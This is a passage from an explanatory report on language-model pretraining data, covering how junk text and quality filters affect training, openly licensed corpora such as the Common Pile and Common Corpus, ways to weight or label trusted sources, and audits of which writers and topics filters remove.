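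Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of deliberately bad text. One was random strings built from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words. The other was additional web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the largest overtook the untouched sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. Random strings gave no consistent benefit, but they did less harm to larger models. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, as when a scrambled sentence about the capital of France puts "France" near "Paris".

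The one lasting harm from the shuffled text was that models trained with it were worse at predicting the first few words of a document, before there was enough context to show whether the words were in order.

### Why large models can absorb bad text

Mohri and colleagues explain this tolerance with a simple mathematical model. Suppose the training data mixes k tasks, some useful and some junk. Task i turns an input x into an output

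y = u_i v_iᵀ x + noise

where u_i and v_i are fixed vectors (lists of numbers). The inputs of different tasks lie in separate directions, so the input alone reveals which task it belongs to. The learner is a matrix of rank r, which means that it can hold at most r independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + the noise

The numbers σ_1 to σ_ρ are the strengths of the patterns in the mixture, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger when its task is more common. The best matrix captures only the r strongest patterns.

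For example, suppose there are two useful patterns with strengths 3 and 1, and a junk pattern with strength 2. A matrix of rank 2 captures only the two strongest patterns, so it misses the useful pattern of strength 1, which adds 1² = 1 to the error. Filtering out the junk would let it capture both useful patterns. A matrix of rank 3 can already capture all three patterns, so filtering doesn't help.

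This fits the experiments, where junk hurt small models far more than large ones. But it is only an analogy for a language model, and it shows why bad text might do no harm without showing why it would help. It also depends heavily on assuming that good and bad inputs are easy to tell apart.

False statements can break that assumption. A page claiming that the capital of France is Copenhagen may begin exactly like a page that gives the right answer, and no amount of capacity lets a model keep both answers and be right every time. The paper's appendix treats this case by imagining a model that answers by a weighted vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote for the correct answer, a the fraction of correct examples that pass the filter, and b the fraction of incorrect ones that pass. After filtering, the correct answer's share is

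P / (P + (1 − P) b/a)

Filtering helps only if the filter is less likely to pass an incorrect example than a correct one. If 90% of the examples are correct and the filter is twice as likely to pass a correct one, the correct share rises to about 95%. But a filter that selects for polished writing could be twice as likely to pass an incorrect example on a topic where the false pages are more polished. The correct share would then fall from 90% to about 82%.

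A careful allowlist should make *b* small, which is the best argument for using one here. But the allowlist can also make *a* small on any topic its sources barely cover. The paper gives the same warning about filters that remove 99% of the data.

Mohri and colleagues checked only briefly how much web pages contradict each other. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Medical genetics averaged 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 refuting ones, and world religions averaged 5.89 supporting pages and no refuting ones. These are exam questions with settled answers, on which few people have a motive to mislead. The share of refuting pages could be much higher for vaccines or elections.

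### How far off the crossover is

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the web, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text became the better training data after about one pass over the smallest sample, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten passes over the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text never became the better choice on the largest sample.

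The researchers extrapolated from these crossing points to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, which is all of Common Crawl before 2023. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both put the crossover near 10^30 FLOPs.

The paper estimates the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, based on a 2025 document from xAI, and cites a 2025 forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The crossover would need 2,000 times the computing of those runs and ten times the 2030 forecast. Since training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, the assumption of 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters making some 40 passes over the pool. With the same amount of computing but only four passes, the model would need roughly 170 trillion parameters. The pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the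 experiments, so the fitted line is extended far beyond the data.

Several other things could move the crossover. All the models were dense, so they used every parameter to process each token. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, may be less stable on bad text. The experiments also left out synthetic text, which is written by other models. If raw web pages help because they contain extra information, good synthetic text would postpone the crossover. If they help mainly by preventing memorisation, synthetic text might prevent it better, and the crossover might never happen. More recent crawls also contain more machine-written pages than the pre-2023 pool, and the effects are unknown.

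Loss is also a narrow measure. The researchers ran three question-answering tests as well and found roughly the same trends with much more noise. They did not test how the models behave after post-training, so a developer who filters to prevent harmful behaviour learns little from the projection.

### The cost to code

A filter can weaken an ability long before text runs out if its definition of quality doesn't cover that ability. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this for code in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, where they compared the DCLM classifier with a method that ignores quality and selects for variety.

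Their method represents each document as a vector z of length 1 and gives it a leverage score:

ℓ(z) = zᵀ (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ z

X holds the vectors of the n documents selected so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when z points in a direction that the selected documents rarely take, so choosing the highest-scoring documents fills gaps in the selection. For example, a document lying entirely along one direction scores about 2 if that direction accounts for half of the selection, and about 100 if it accounts for 1%.

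Ma and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, using each method to select 40% of the available web text. They measured accuracy on seven language tests and the number of bits the models used to encode each byte of code (fewer is better).

| Web text | Language accuracy | Bits per byte of code | Bits per byte after adding code data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM quality classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 | 0.637 |
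| Leverage scores | 48.9% | 2.56 | 0.625 |
| Random selection | 47.7% | 2.73 | 0.645 |

Filtering with the quality classifier gave the best language scores but worse code scores than selecting text for variety. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier discarding too many web pages related to code. The gap narrowed greatly, but did not close, when code made up 30% of the training mixture. The classifier still gave better code scores than random selection, so its effect on coding is better described as a missed possible gain than as damage.

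The same experiments included a method closer to relying on trusted sources, the importance resampling of Xie and colleagues, which was used to select web text resembling Wikipedia and books. Training on this text gave a score of 44.8% on the language tests, lower than training on randomly selected text.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what limited training. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which proposes a new scaling law for repeated text, distinguishes training limited by computing, by data and by model size. The 2024 experiments were limited by computing and had plenty of good pages, so strict filters worked best. Mohri and colleagues' larger models were limited by data, so discarding any of it eventually hurt performance. Their smallest model was limited by its size and lacked the capacity to absorb low-quality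 text.

Gao's result has a different cause. The amount of text was the same at every level of filtering, but the strictest filters left too little variety. The code results have the same cause. Neither more computing nor repeating the text fixes this, but developers who know what is missing can sometimes add it from another source, as Ma and colleagues did with code.

Scarcity of text is a mild problem for present-day developers with large crawls. Reflection's training of Beam averaged only 1.7 passes over its distinct text, well within the range where repetition does almost no harm. Scarcity could be much more serious for a developer limited to a literal allowlist. If the approved sources contained one trillion tokens and the training run were as long as Beam's, at 23.8 trillion tokens, the model would make about 24 passes. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those passes would be about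 as useful as 13 trillion fresh tokens, so nearly half of the training would be wasted. The waste would grow with every increase in computing unless the list grew too.

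## Models trained on vetted sources alone, and recipes that keep the rest

Several groups have built corpora by approving sources one at a time, and some have trained models on nothing else. Most chose sources for their licences, so their results tell us more about training on legally permitted sources than about training on accurate publishers. Each model also differs from its rivals in several ways at once, which makes the effect of the sources hard to isolate. The models still show what a developer can achieve without the general web.

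### Building the Common Pile

The Common Pile holds eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Common Pile v0.1* how they collected it and used it to train two models called Comma. They accepted public domain text and text whose licence lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This includes Wikipedia, whose licence requires people to give credit and to share adaptations on the same terms. They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use or altered versions.

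Licence labels can be wrong because people sometimes repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, a practice Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They rejected sources where they weren't confident that the copyright holder had supplied the label, including the scientific catalogue OpenAlex and a ready-made collection of YouTube transcripts. To replace the transcripts, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos.

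For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons marks, then checked by hand the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept only those that license all their content openly. They also left out text written by language models, because it is legally unclear whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce openly licensed output.

Source code made up 63% of the eight terabytes, and patents another 13%. Filters for language, scanning errors and toxicity, along with stricter rules for code, left 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

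The proportions were still odd, because they reflected which institutions publish openly. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and used the test scores to decide how much weight to give each source. Patents went from 36% of the filtered text to 4% of the training mixture, while one collection of scientific papers went from 10% to 27%. The first Comma model has seven billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, which meant six passes over many of the sources. The second was trained on two trillion tokens, which meant 16 passes over some sources.

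### Where Comma wins and loses

Kandpal and colleagues compared the first Comma model with five older models that have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, but with unlicensed text.

| Test | What it measures | Comma | Range of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 36.5 | 11.1–27.6 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | 35.5 | 15.9–33.9 |
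| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.8 | 42.8–50.8 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 42.4 | 27.8–45.2 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science combined with common knowledge | 47.0 | 48.2–51.2 |
| PIQA | Practical sense about everyday objects | 70.8 | 76.0–78.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 62.6 | 70.3–77.6 |
| Average of 11 tests | | 54.7 | 48.6–54.5 |

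Comma had a slightly higher average than the other five models. It beat all five at programming and hard science questions, but lost to all five on the three tests that depend most on everyday knowledge.

Training for twice as long did little to change this. The second Comma model averaged 57.4, between two models with similar training budgets, Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeek's early model (58.8). Its HellaSwag score rose only to 64.4, while Llama 2 scored 76.2.

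The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024, so matching them is a modest achievement. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same tests and scored 77.0 on MMLU. Much of that lead may come from the longer training. But training for that long on the Common Pile would require repeating it nearly 80 times, far beyond the point where Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition stops helping.

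Kandpal and colleagues also compared several corpora by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The corpora included OSCAR, a lightly filtered crawl, and FineWeb, a carefully filtered one.

| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M (openly licensed) | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |
| Common Corpus (openly licensed) | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
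| Comma mixture (openly licensed) | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

Random guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so small differences in that column mean little. The differences on the two everyday tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, are much larger, and the data must have caused them because nothing else varied. The Comma mixture matched FineWeb on school science but scored eight points lower on both everyday tests.

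The researchers suggest that the Common Pile lacks relevant text, citing evidence that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, all of which are scarce in openly licensed sources. This fits the topic mixtures that Wettig and colleagues estimated, in which home and hobbies mattered far more for HellaSwag than for MMLU. The explanation is a plausible inference, but confirming it would require showing that scores recover when openly licensed blogs and hobby pages are added.

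### Other openly licensed corpora

Common Corpus (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest openly licensed corpus, at two trillion tokens. It contains government records, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, code and text from a few large websites. It is an alternative to a web crawl and overlaps little with one. Among the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a crawled dataset, less than 2% of pages also appear in Common Corpus.

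Langlais and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the corpus and compared it with Google's Gemma 3 1B. On a test of grammar in many languages, their model scored 0.797 and Gemma scored 0.799. On XStoryCloze, which asks for the sensible ending to a short story and where guessing would score 0.5, their model scored 0.526 and Gemma scored 0.594. Too little training, rather than the choice of sources, could explain the lower score, since OLMo 1B, which was trained on web data, scored only 0.517. The researchers say that the corpus is large enough only for small models and has no examples of following instructions.

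In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) apply a much stricter legal test to 132 million documents. A document passes if it was free of copyright when it was created, as US federal documents are, if it has since entered the public domain, or if its licence leaves users almost unrestricted. Wikipedia fails because they doubt that a model can credit the writers behind each answer, and because the licence might oblige developers to release their models on the same terms. The remaining corpus consists almost entirely of government and legal documents, and training on it gave the lowest average score in Kandpal and colleagues' comparison.

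*The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) combines 41 sources into 155 billion tokens of German text. It starts with the German part of Common Corpus, which its stricter licensing and quality rules cut from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. Newspapers make up 47% of the corpus, and cultural works, mostly books, make up another 35%. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) provides 3.1 billion words of Polish text published before 1918 and models trained from scratch on it.

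The Dutch national model GPT-NL is built entirely on legally obtained text. The part of its data that anyone can download holds 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of code, and 48 billion of German and Danish (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, 2026). Dutch publishers added private archives from more than 30 news titles, which TNO expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025). The full training set is about 540 billion tokens, repeated three times, according to slides from GPT-NL (2026).

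GPT-NL's developers designed it to interpret the documents it is given and accept that it will know less about the world, so general knowledge is a poor test of whether they succeeded. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* describes its early summarising results as encouraging. A test version came out in February 2026, and CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* gives the end of the year as the expected date for a public version.

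| Corpus | Size in billions of tokens | Main contents | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 1,999 | Government records, old books and newspapers, science, code | Included |
| KL3M | 580 in the version prepared for training | US government and court documents | Excluded |
| GPT-NL public corpus | 523 | Code, English, Dutch | Excluded |
| Common Pile | About 460 after filtering | Patents, code, scientific papers | Included |
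| German Commons | 155 | Old newspapers and books | Included |

Even Common Corpus is only about a seventh the size of the distinct text that Reflection used to train Beam.

### Why a licence says little about accuracy

Open licensing is a legal test, so it can admit sources of very different reliability. The Common Pile's news section includes the Indian fact-checkers Alt News and Factly, as well as Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. All three publish under the same Creative Commons licence. A curator choosing for accuracy would probably treat them differently.

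Because of copyright, these projects also tend to use old editions instead of current ones. KL3M uses the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, a standard American reference, because recent editions are under copyright. Bommarito and colleagues note that many legal definitions have stayed stable for centuries, but a medical handbook from 1910 would be dangerous. Langlais and colleagues found so much offensive language in their old public-domain books and newspapers that they built a classifier to remove it.

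Curators don't even agree on the legal test for including a source. Common Corpus includes text from OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, both of which Kandpal and colleagues rejected. Bommarito and colleagues say that Common Corpus contains a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted material. Because open German text is so scarce, Gienapp and colleagues accept the licence labels that libraries and public institutions provide without checking them independently.

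Van Oort and colleagues ask separately whether each dataset is useful, whether they may lawfully use it, and whether it contains much harmful or biased text. They excluded Wikipedia on legal grounds and Reddit because of its offensive and outdated opinions. A developer who wanted a corpus of accurate sources would also need to ask about errors.

### What these corpora lack

News makes up only 0.04% of the Comma mixture, even after six repetitions. In the German Commons, news is the largest category, but nearly all of it comes from historical archives, some of which go back to 1671. Wikinews, the only source made up of recent articles, supplies about 10 million of the 73 billion news tokens.

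The Common Pile contains plenty of conversation, but it is mostly about technical subjects. Questions and answers from Stack Exchange, discussions of code on GitHub and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system make up 20% of the mixture. Few people discuss a divorce or a difficult teenager in these places. Everyday advice is even rarer. Foodista, a recipe site, supplies 0.01% of the tokens.

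Developers sometimes remove popular culture on purpose. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, built a 211-billion-token corpus from permissively licensed text and other text they considered legally low-risk. They removed English Wikipedia articles on films, sporting events and living people. They wanted to stop models from memorising facts about real people, who might object to false statements.

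Nguyen and colleagues also measured losses on HellaSwag and PIQA. On both tests, models trained on their own corpus scored about the same as those trained on the Comma mixture and below those trained on the unlicensed corpora. None of the tests described so far covers recent news, films or personal advice, so any loss there is inferred from what the corpora contain.

talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* gives a rare measurement of how much a model loses by training only on old text. It describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The developers also trained a second model on FineWeb, with the same design and amount of computing. The model trained on old text did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. Missing events and inventions therefore explain about half of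 the loss. Scanning errors and subjects that old books neglected might account for some of the rest.

A looser restriction can do much less damage. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on data that excluded only websites whose owners had opted out of crawling. As of January 2025, excluding those sites did almost no harm to general knowledge. However, excluding major publishers lowered performance in biomedical research, where a few companies hold much of the best text. This approach resembles a blocklist because it keeps every site that had not opted out.

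### Company filings as specialised training data

The case for vetted text is stronger in narrow fields. In *BeanCounter*, Wang and Levy (2024) assembled 159 billion tokens from documents that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They expect this text to be unusually accurate because chief executives and finance officers have to certify the filings, and investors can sue over false or misleading ones. They also moved filings by companies known to have committed fraud into a separate set of about 300 million tokens. They identified these companies from the SEC's enforcement actions, so undetected fraud remains in the main set.

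This comes much closer than a licence check to choosing sources for trustworthiness. Less than 0.1% of the text appears in C4, an ordinary web corpus.

Wang and Levy continued the pretraining of two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Microsoft's Phi-1.5, on these filings. The models then produced 18% to 33% less toxic text. Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve AI* reports that the models' scores also rose by up to about 4% on two financial tasks. The tasks were to recognise the names of companies, people and places, and to judge whether a sentence from the financial news was good or bad for a share price.

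Both models had already finished ordinary pretraining, so the result is better evidence for adding vetted text than for training on it alone. The filings also contain little about some groups of people. The term "LGBTQ" appears in 0.17% of them, compared with 0.37% of documents in C4. The sentences around the term are 89% less toxic on average in the filings, but a model trained only on filings would learn little about gay people's lives.

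### Giving trusted text more weight

The simplest way to favour trusted sources without excluding others is to repeat the trusted ones during training. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens from trusted publishers in a pool of 10 trillion. Training on those tokens five times and everything else once raises their share from 1% to 4.8%. Five passes is few enough that the repetition does little harm.

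The closest test of this choice is an experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which repeating the best documents worked better when they also kept some of the weaker ones. But they ranked documents by a quality classifier's score, and ranking publishers by reliability might work better or worse.

Setting the weights by hand is also difficult. Kandpal and colleagues found that the amount of text in a source poorly predicted how well a model trained on it would perform. An automatic method they tried for choosing weights did no better than their own judgement. The right weights also depend on the available computing power, as the crossover experiments in the previous section showed for filters.

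### Saving trusted text for the end

Near the end of training, developers lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model's parameters. Many save their best sources for this stage because little training comes afterward that could overwrite what the model learns.

Comma's last training stage used about 38 billion tokens, under 4% of the total. In that stage, open-access books rose from 2% to 16% of the mixture, and patents fell to zero. Kandpal and colleagues also trained two variants for comparison. One used the main mixture throughout. The other had three equal stages, beginning with text that was two-thirds patents and ending with the sources that seemed best and most relevant to the tests.

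| Order of the text | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| Main mixture, then a short stage of the best sources | 53.6 |
| Main mixture throughout | 53.8 |
| Mostly patents first, main mixture second, best sources last | 53.5 |

These differences are too small to favour any of the three runs. Averaging several saved versions of the model from its last stage helped more, raising the first score from 53.6 to the 54.7 reported earlier. The model in the three-stage run spent a third of its training mostly on patents and old books but scored about as well as the others, so weak text early on did no lasting harm to its scores. But all three runs used only vetted sources, so they can't show what happens when a developer trains on the open web first.

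*Anchored Decoding* (2026) used a similar plan for TinyComma, a smaller model with 1.8 billion parameters. TinyComma was trained on 156 billion tokens from the whole Common Pile, then on 13.5 billion from three parts of it: 70% Wikimedia, 15% open-access books and 15% examples of specific tasks. It beat other low-copyright-risk models of its size, but that comparison does not show how much the final stage contributed.

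BeanCounter is better evidence for adding trusted text late, since its two base models had already been trained on other text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* also tried adding copyrighted text to models that had started without it, and concludes that adding such text later in training may help with specialised subjects. A company could therefore start with text it can use freely and buy a smaller amount of expert material to add near the end.

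### Labelling each document with its source

A developer can also put a label, such as the name of the source website, in front of each document during training. The model then learns how text tends to differ between sources, and the developer doesn't have to discard any documents.

Labels could help with the hard case that Mohri and colleagues identified, where a false page begins exactly like a true one. Suppose 1,000 pages give the date of a battle in much the same words, and only 400 are right. Forty of the 1,000 come from encyclopedias, and 38 of those are right. A model that has learned these pages perfectly without labels gives the correct date a probability of 40%. If each page is labeled with its source's name, the model can learn to raise that to 95% after an encyclopedia's name. The developer can then put that name in front of users' questions.

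Labeling sources works only if the model applies what it has learned about a source to questions the source never covered. It might instead copy the encyclopedia's style while still repeating the web's mistakes. The model also learns the trusted source's errors, just as it would with an allowlist.

Dates are another kind of label. Wang and Levy cite earlier research in which information about time helped language models recall facts that change, such as who is president. Their own corpus records when each filing became public, to the second. Common Corpus stores the web address and licence of most of its documents. Curated collections are therefore well suited to labelling, while an ordinary crawl shows where a page came from but often not when it was written.

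### Rewriting poor text

Developers can also have a language model rewrite a page, hoping to keep its information while improving its form. The idea owes much to Microsoft's phi models, a series of small models that began in 2023 and was trained largely on textbook-style text, much of it written by other models. Nguyen and colleagues cite a later model in the series, Phi-4, as evidence that machine-written text and rewritten web pages improve performance.

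MixtureVitae follows that example, partly because permissively licensed sources contain so little reasoning and dialogue. It combines an allowlist of government and international sites with other sites known to have open licences and pages found by searching for licence marks. It also includes rewritten web pages and a large amount of machine-written instructions, worked problems and code exercises.

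Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of each corpus gave these results, as the fraction of problems solved:

| Corpus | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Comma mixture | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Common Corpus | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Models trained on DCLM-Baseline, which isn't restricted by licence, did as badly at mathematics as those trained on Common Corpus, so the weakness has little to do with licensing. Both corpora lack worked problems.

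Nguyen and colleagues tested which parts of MixtureVitae mattered by removing one part at a time and training on 100 billion tokens. The GSM8K score fell from 0.47 to 0.03 without the instruction and mathematics data, but only to 0.41 without the web portion. The web portion mixed original pages with rewritten ones, so the experiment did not measure the effect of rewriting separately.

Rewriting can also bring back what the curator tried to exclude. The models that wrote MixtureVitae's instructions have permissive licences, but a model's licence does not cover the text it learned from. Van Oort and colleagues allow machine-written text only when every fact comes from a source they can trace. Because they had excluded Wikipedia, they took facts from Wikidata, a public-domain database, and used a simple program to turn each into a Dutch sentence. Rephrasing the sentences with Phi-4 made them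 less repetitive, but they still fell short of human writing.

Using a language model to repair scanned text can also rewrite it. Langlais and colleagues corrected errors in old books and newspapers this way and found the model generally faithful to the originals, but on badly damaged pages it can fill in text that nobody could read. A historian using a model trained on those pages could not tell which sentences were from the nineteenth century and which were machine guesses.

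## Audits of whose writing and which topics filters remove

Anyone can see what a corpus of approved sources leaves out by reading the list of sources. A filtered web crawl is harder to check because developers rarely publish the pages they discarded. Researchers therefore audit filters by running them on text with known authors or subjects and comparing the retention rates or scores of different groups.

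Audits link text to groups of people in different ways. Some use records of who published a page, some search for words that name a group, and some estimate the writer's dialect from the wording. Anyone can write a page that mentions gay people, so a high removal rate for such pages doesn't show that a filter removes gay people's writing. A high removal rate also doesn't show why a filter removes more of a group's text. Rural newspapers might score badly because of their subjects or article length, and a regression can control for these factors only if the researchers measured them.

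The main audits have tested quality filters, blocklists and toxicity classifiers. Auditing an allowlist would be simpler, since it would only require counting how many of a group's pages appear on the approved sites.

### School newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 quality filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit an audit because they are all the same kind of publication and can be matched by location to census data about the area.

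For 968 of the schools, the researchers ran a regression on each newspaper's average score, which can range from 0 to 1. The average rose by about 0.01 with any one of these differences:

- a county population that was 14 percentage points more urban
- a share of adults with degrees that was 17 points higher
- a doubling of local home values
- a fourfold increase in the number of students

Each of these effects is small, but they add up. The regression predicts an average score about 0.12 higher for a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 than for a school of the same size in a wholly rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000.

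Together, the features explained only 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers. The effect of wealth is also hard to separate from the effects of related factors. When Gururangan and colleagues added the racial make-up of each school, home values stopped being a significant predictor, although the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect themselves. When they instead added the 2016 Republican vote, which was associated with lower scores, neither home values nor rural location remained significant. Parental education and school size stayed significant in every version.

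An article's subject affected its score much more than its school's location did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 0.25 higher. Doubling an article's length added 0.09, while using "I" or "you" subtracted 0.05. A cheerful profile of a graduating student scored 0.001, and a report on the American footballer Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign scored 0.99. GPT-3's randomised cut-off would keep the report about 91% of the time and the profile about 0.2% of the time.

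The researchers scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly, which is the more worrying result for a developer who wants accurate text. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

The scores also had little to do with other measures of good writing. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the correlation between the examiners' marks and the filter's scores was only 0.12. The exam question mattered far more, with essays about advertising averaging 0.74 and essays about travelling in groups averaging 0.05.

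An actual list of approved sources should do better on accuracy, since a curator can leave out unreliable outlets. But the curator would probably also leave out school newspapers, from rich and poor schools alike.

### Websites by topic and occupation

High school journalism is a narrow kind of writing. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, covered far more of the web by using the "about" pages on which people and companies describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million English-language websites with such a page and took one other page at random from each. From the descriptions, they extracted the site's topic, its country and, for individuals, the roles the owner claimed, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran ten filters over the random pages, some to measure quality and others to identify English.

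The audit compared several reference corpora under two policies. One keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, and the other removes only the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter ignored topic, the first policy would keep 10% of the pages on every topic, and the second would remove 10%.

| Reference corpus | Topic with most pages in the top tenth | Topic with most pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
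| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Pages popular on Reddit | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning and other services (22%) |

The choice of trusted examples therefore partly determines which subjects a filter favors, and so which occupations it favors. With pages popular on Reddit as the reference corpus, 43% of game developers' pages ranked in the top tenth, while 31% of home inspectors' pages ranked in the bottom tenth. With Wikipedia as the reference, a third of sopranos' pages ranked in the top tenth. About a fifth of the pages by wedding planners, dental assistants and women who call themselves "momma" ranked in the bottom tenth.

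Lucy and colleagues found a small but significant link between an occupation's prestige and its pages' scores. In their regressions on the quality classifiers' scores, many topics had stronger effects than location or whether the site belonged to an individual. A home inspector's page probably scores badly because of its topic and not because the classifier detects the writer's social standing, though the effect on the corpus is the same either way.

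Individuals' pages survived filtering more often than organisations' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for editing. A set of simple rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's gross domestic product and its pages' scores. But several filters removed more pages from Asian websites than from European ones, partly because language identifiers failed to recognise the Asian sites' English.

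The audit measured how often filters removed pages, not whether the pages were worth keeping. When the researchers read pages from some of the most heavily filtered topics, they found product names and specifications that made sense only beside a picture. A model probably learns little from a list of necklace sizes and might learn more from a home inspector's explanation of damp, but both count equally in the removal rates.

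An allowlist would exclude far more of these sites than any of the quality filters. A list of 10,000 approved sites could include at most 0.1% of the 10.3 million in the audit.

### Blocked words and dialect

Blocklists can also remove whole subjects. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist. C4's rule deletes any page that contains a listed word, however the word is used. The list's original purpose was to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggested queries, so it includes plain terms such as "sex".

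The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law or politics.

Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. They read a sample of 50 such pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so most of the sample was the kind of page the blocklist targets. The rest included discussions of same-sex marriage and dating, which a model needs to answer ordinary questions about gay people's lives.

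Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages the model labelled African American English, 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. At those rates, the ratio of African American English pages to White-aligned English pages falls by 38%.

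The labels are much less reliable than these figures suggest. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English judge 1,054 C4 texts that the same model had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore covers much text that is not in the dialect, and the true rate for African American English could be higher or lower.

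Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality. They compared web texts that the dialect model labelled African American with an equal number that it labelled White-aligned. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to the texts labelled African American. But those texts were also about a third shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that a quality filter can penalise short articles. Deas and colleagues had selected texts with a probability of at least 0.8, but the native speakers in their study found the dialect in less than a third of the C4 sample in that range.

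Two of the three exceptions were quality filters with Wikipedia in the reference corpus, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little informal English. Subject matter may again explain this. Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia-based classifier favours pages about music, and the dialect model tends to pick out pages full of musicians' names.

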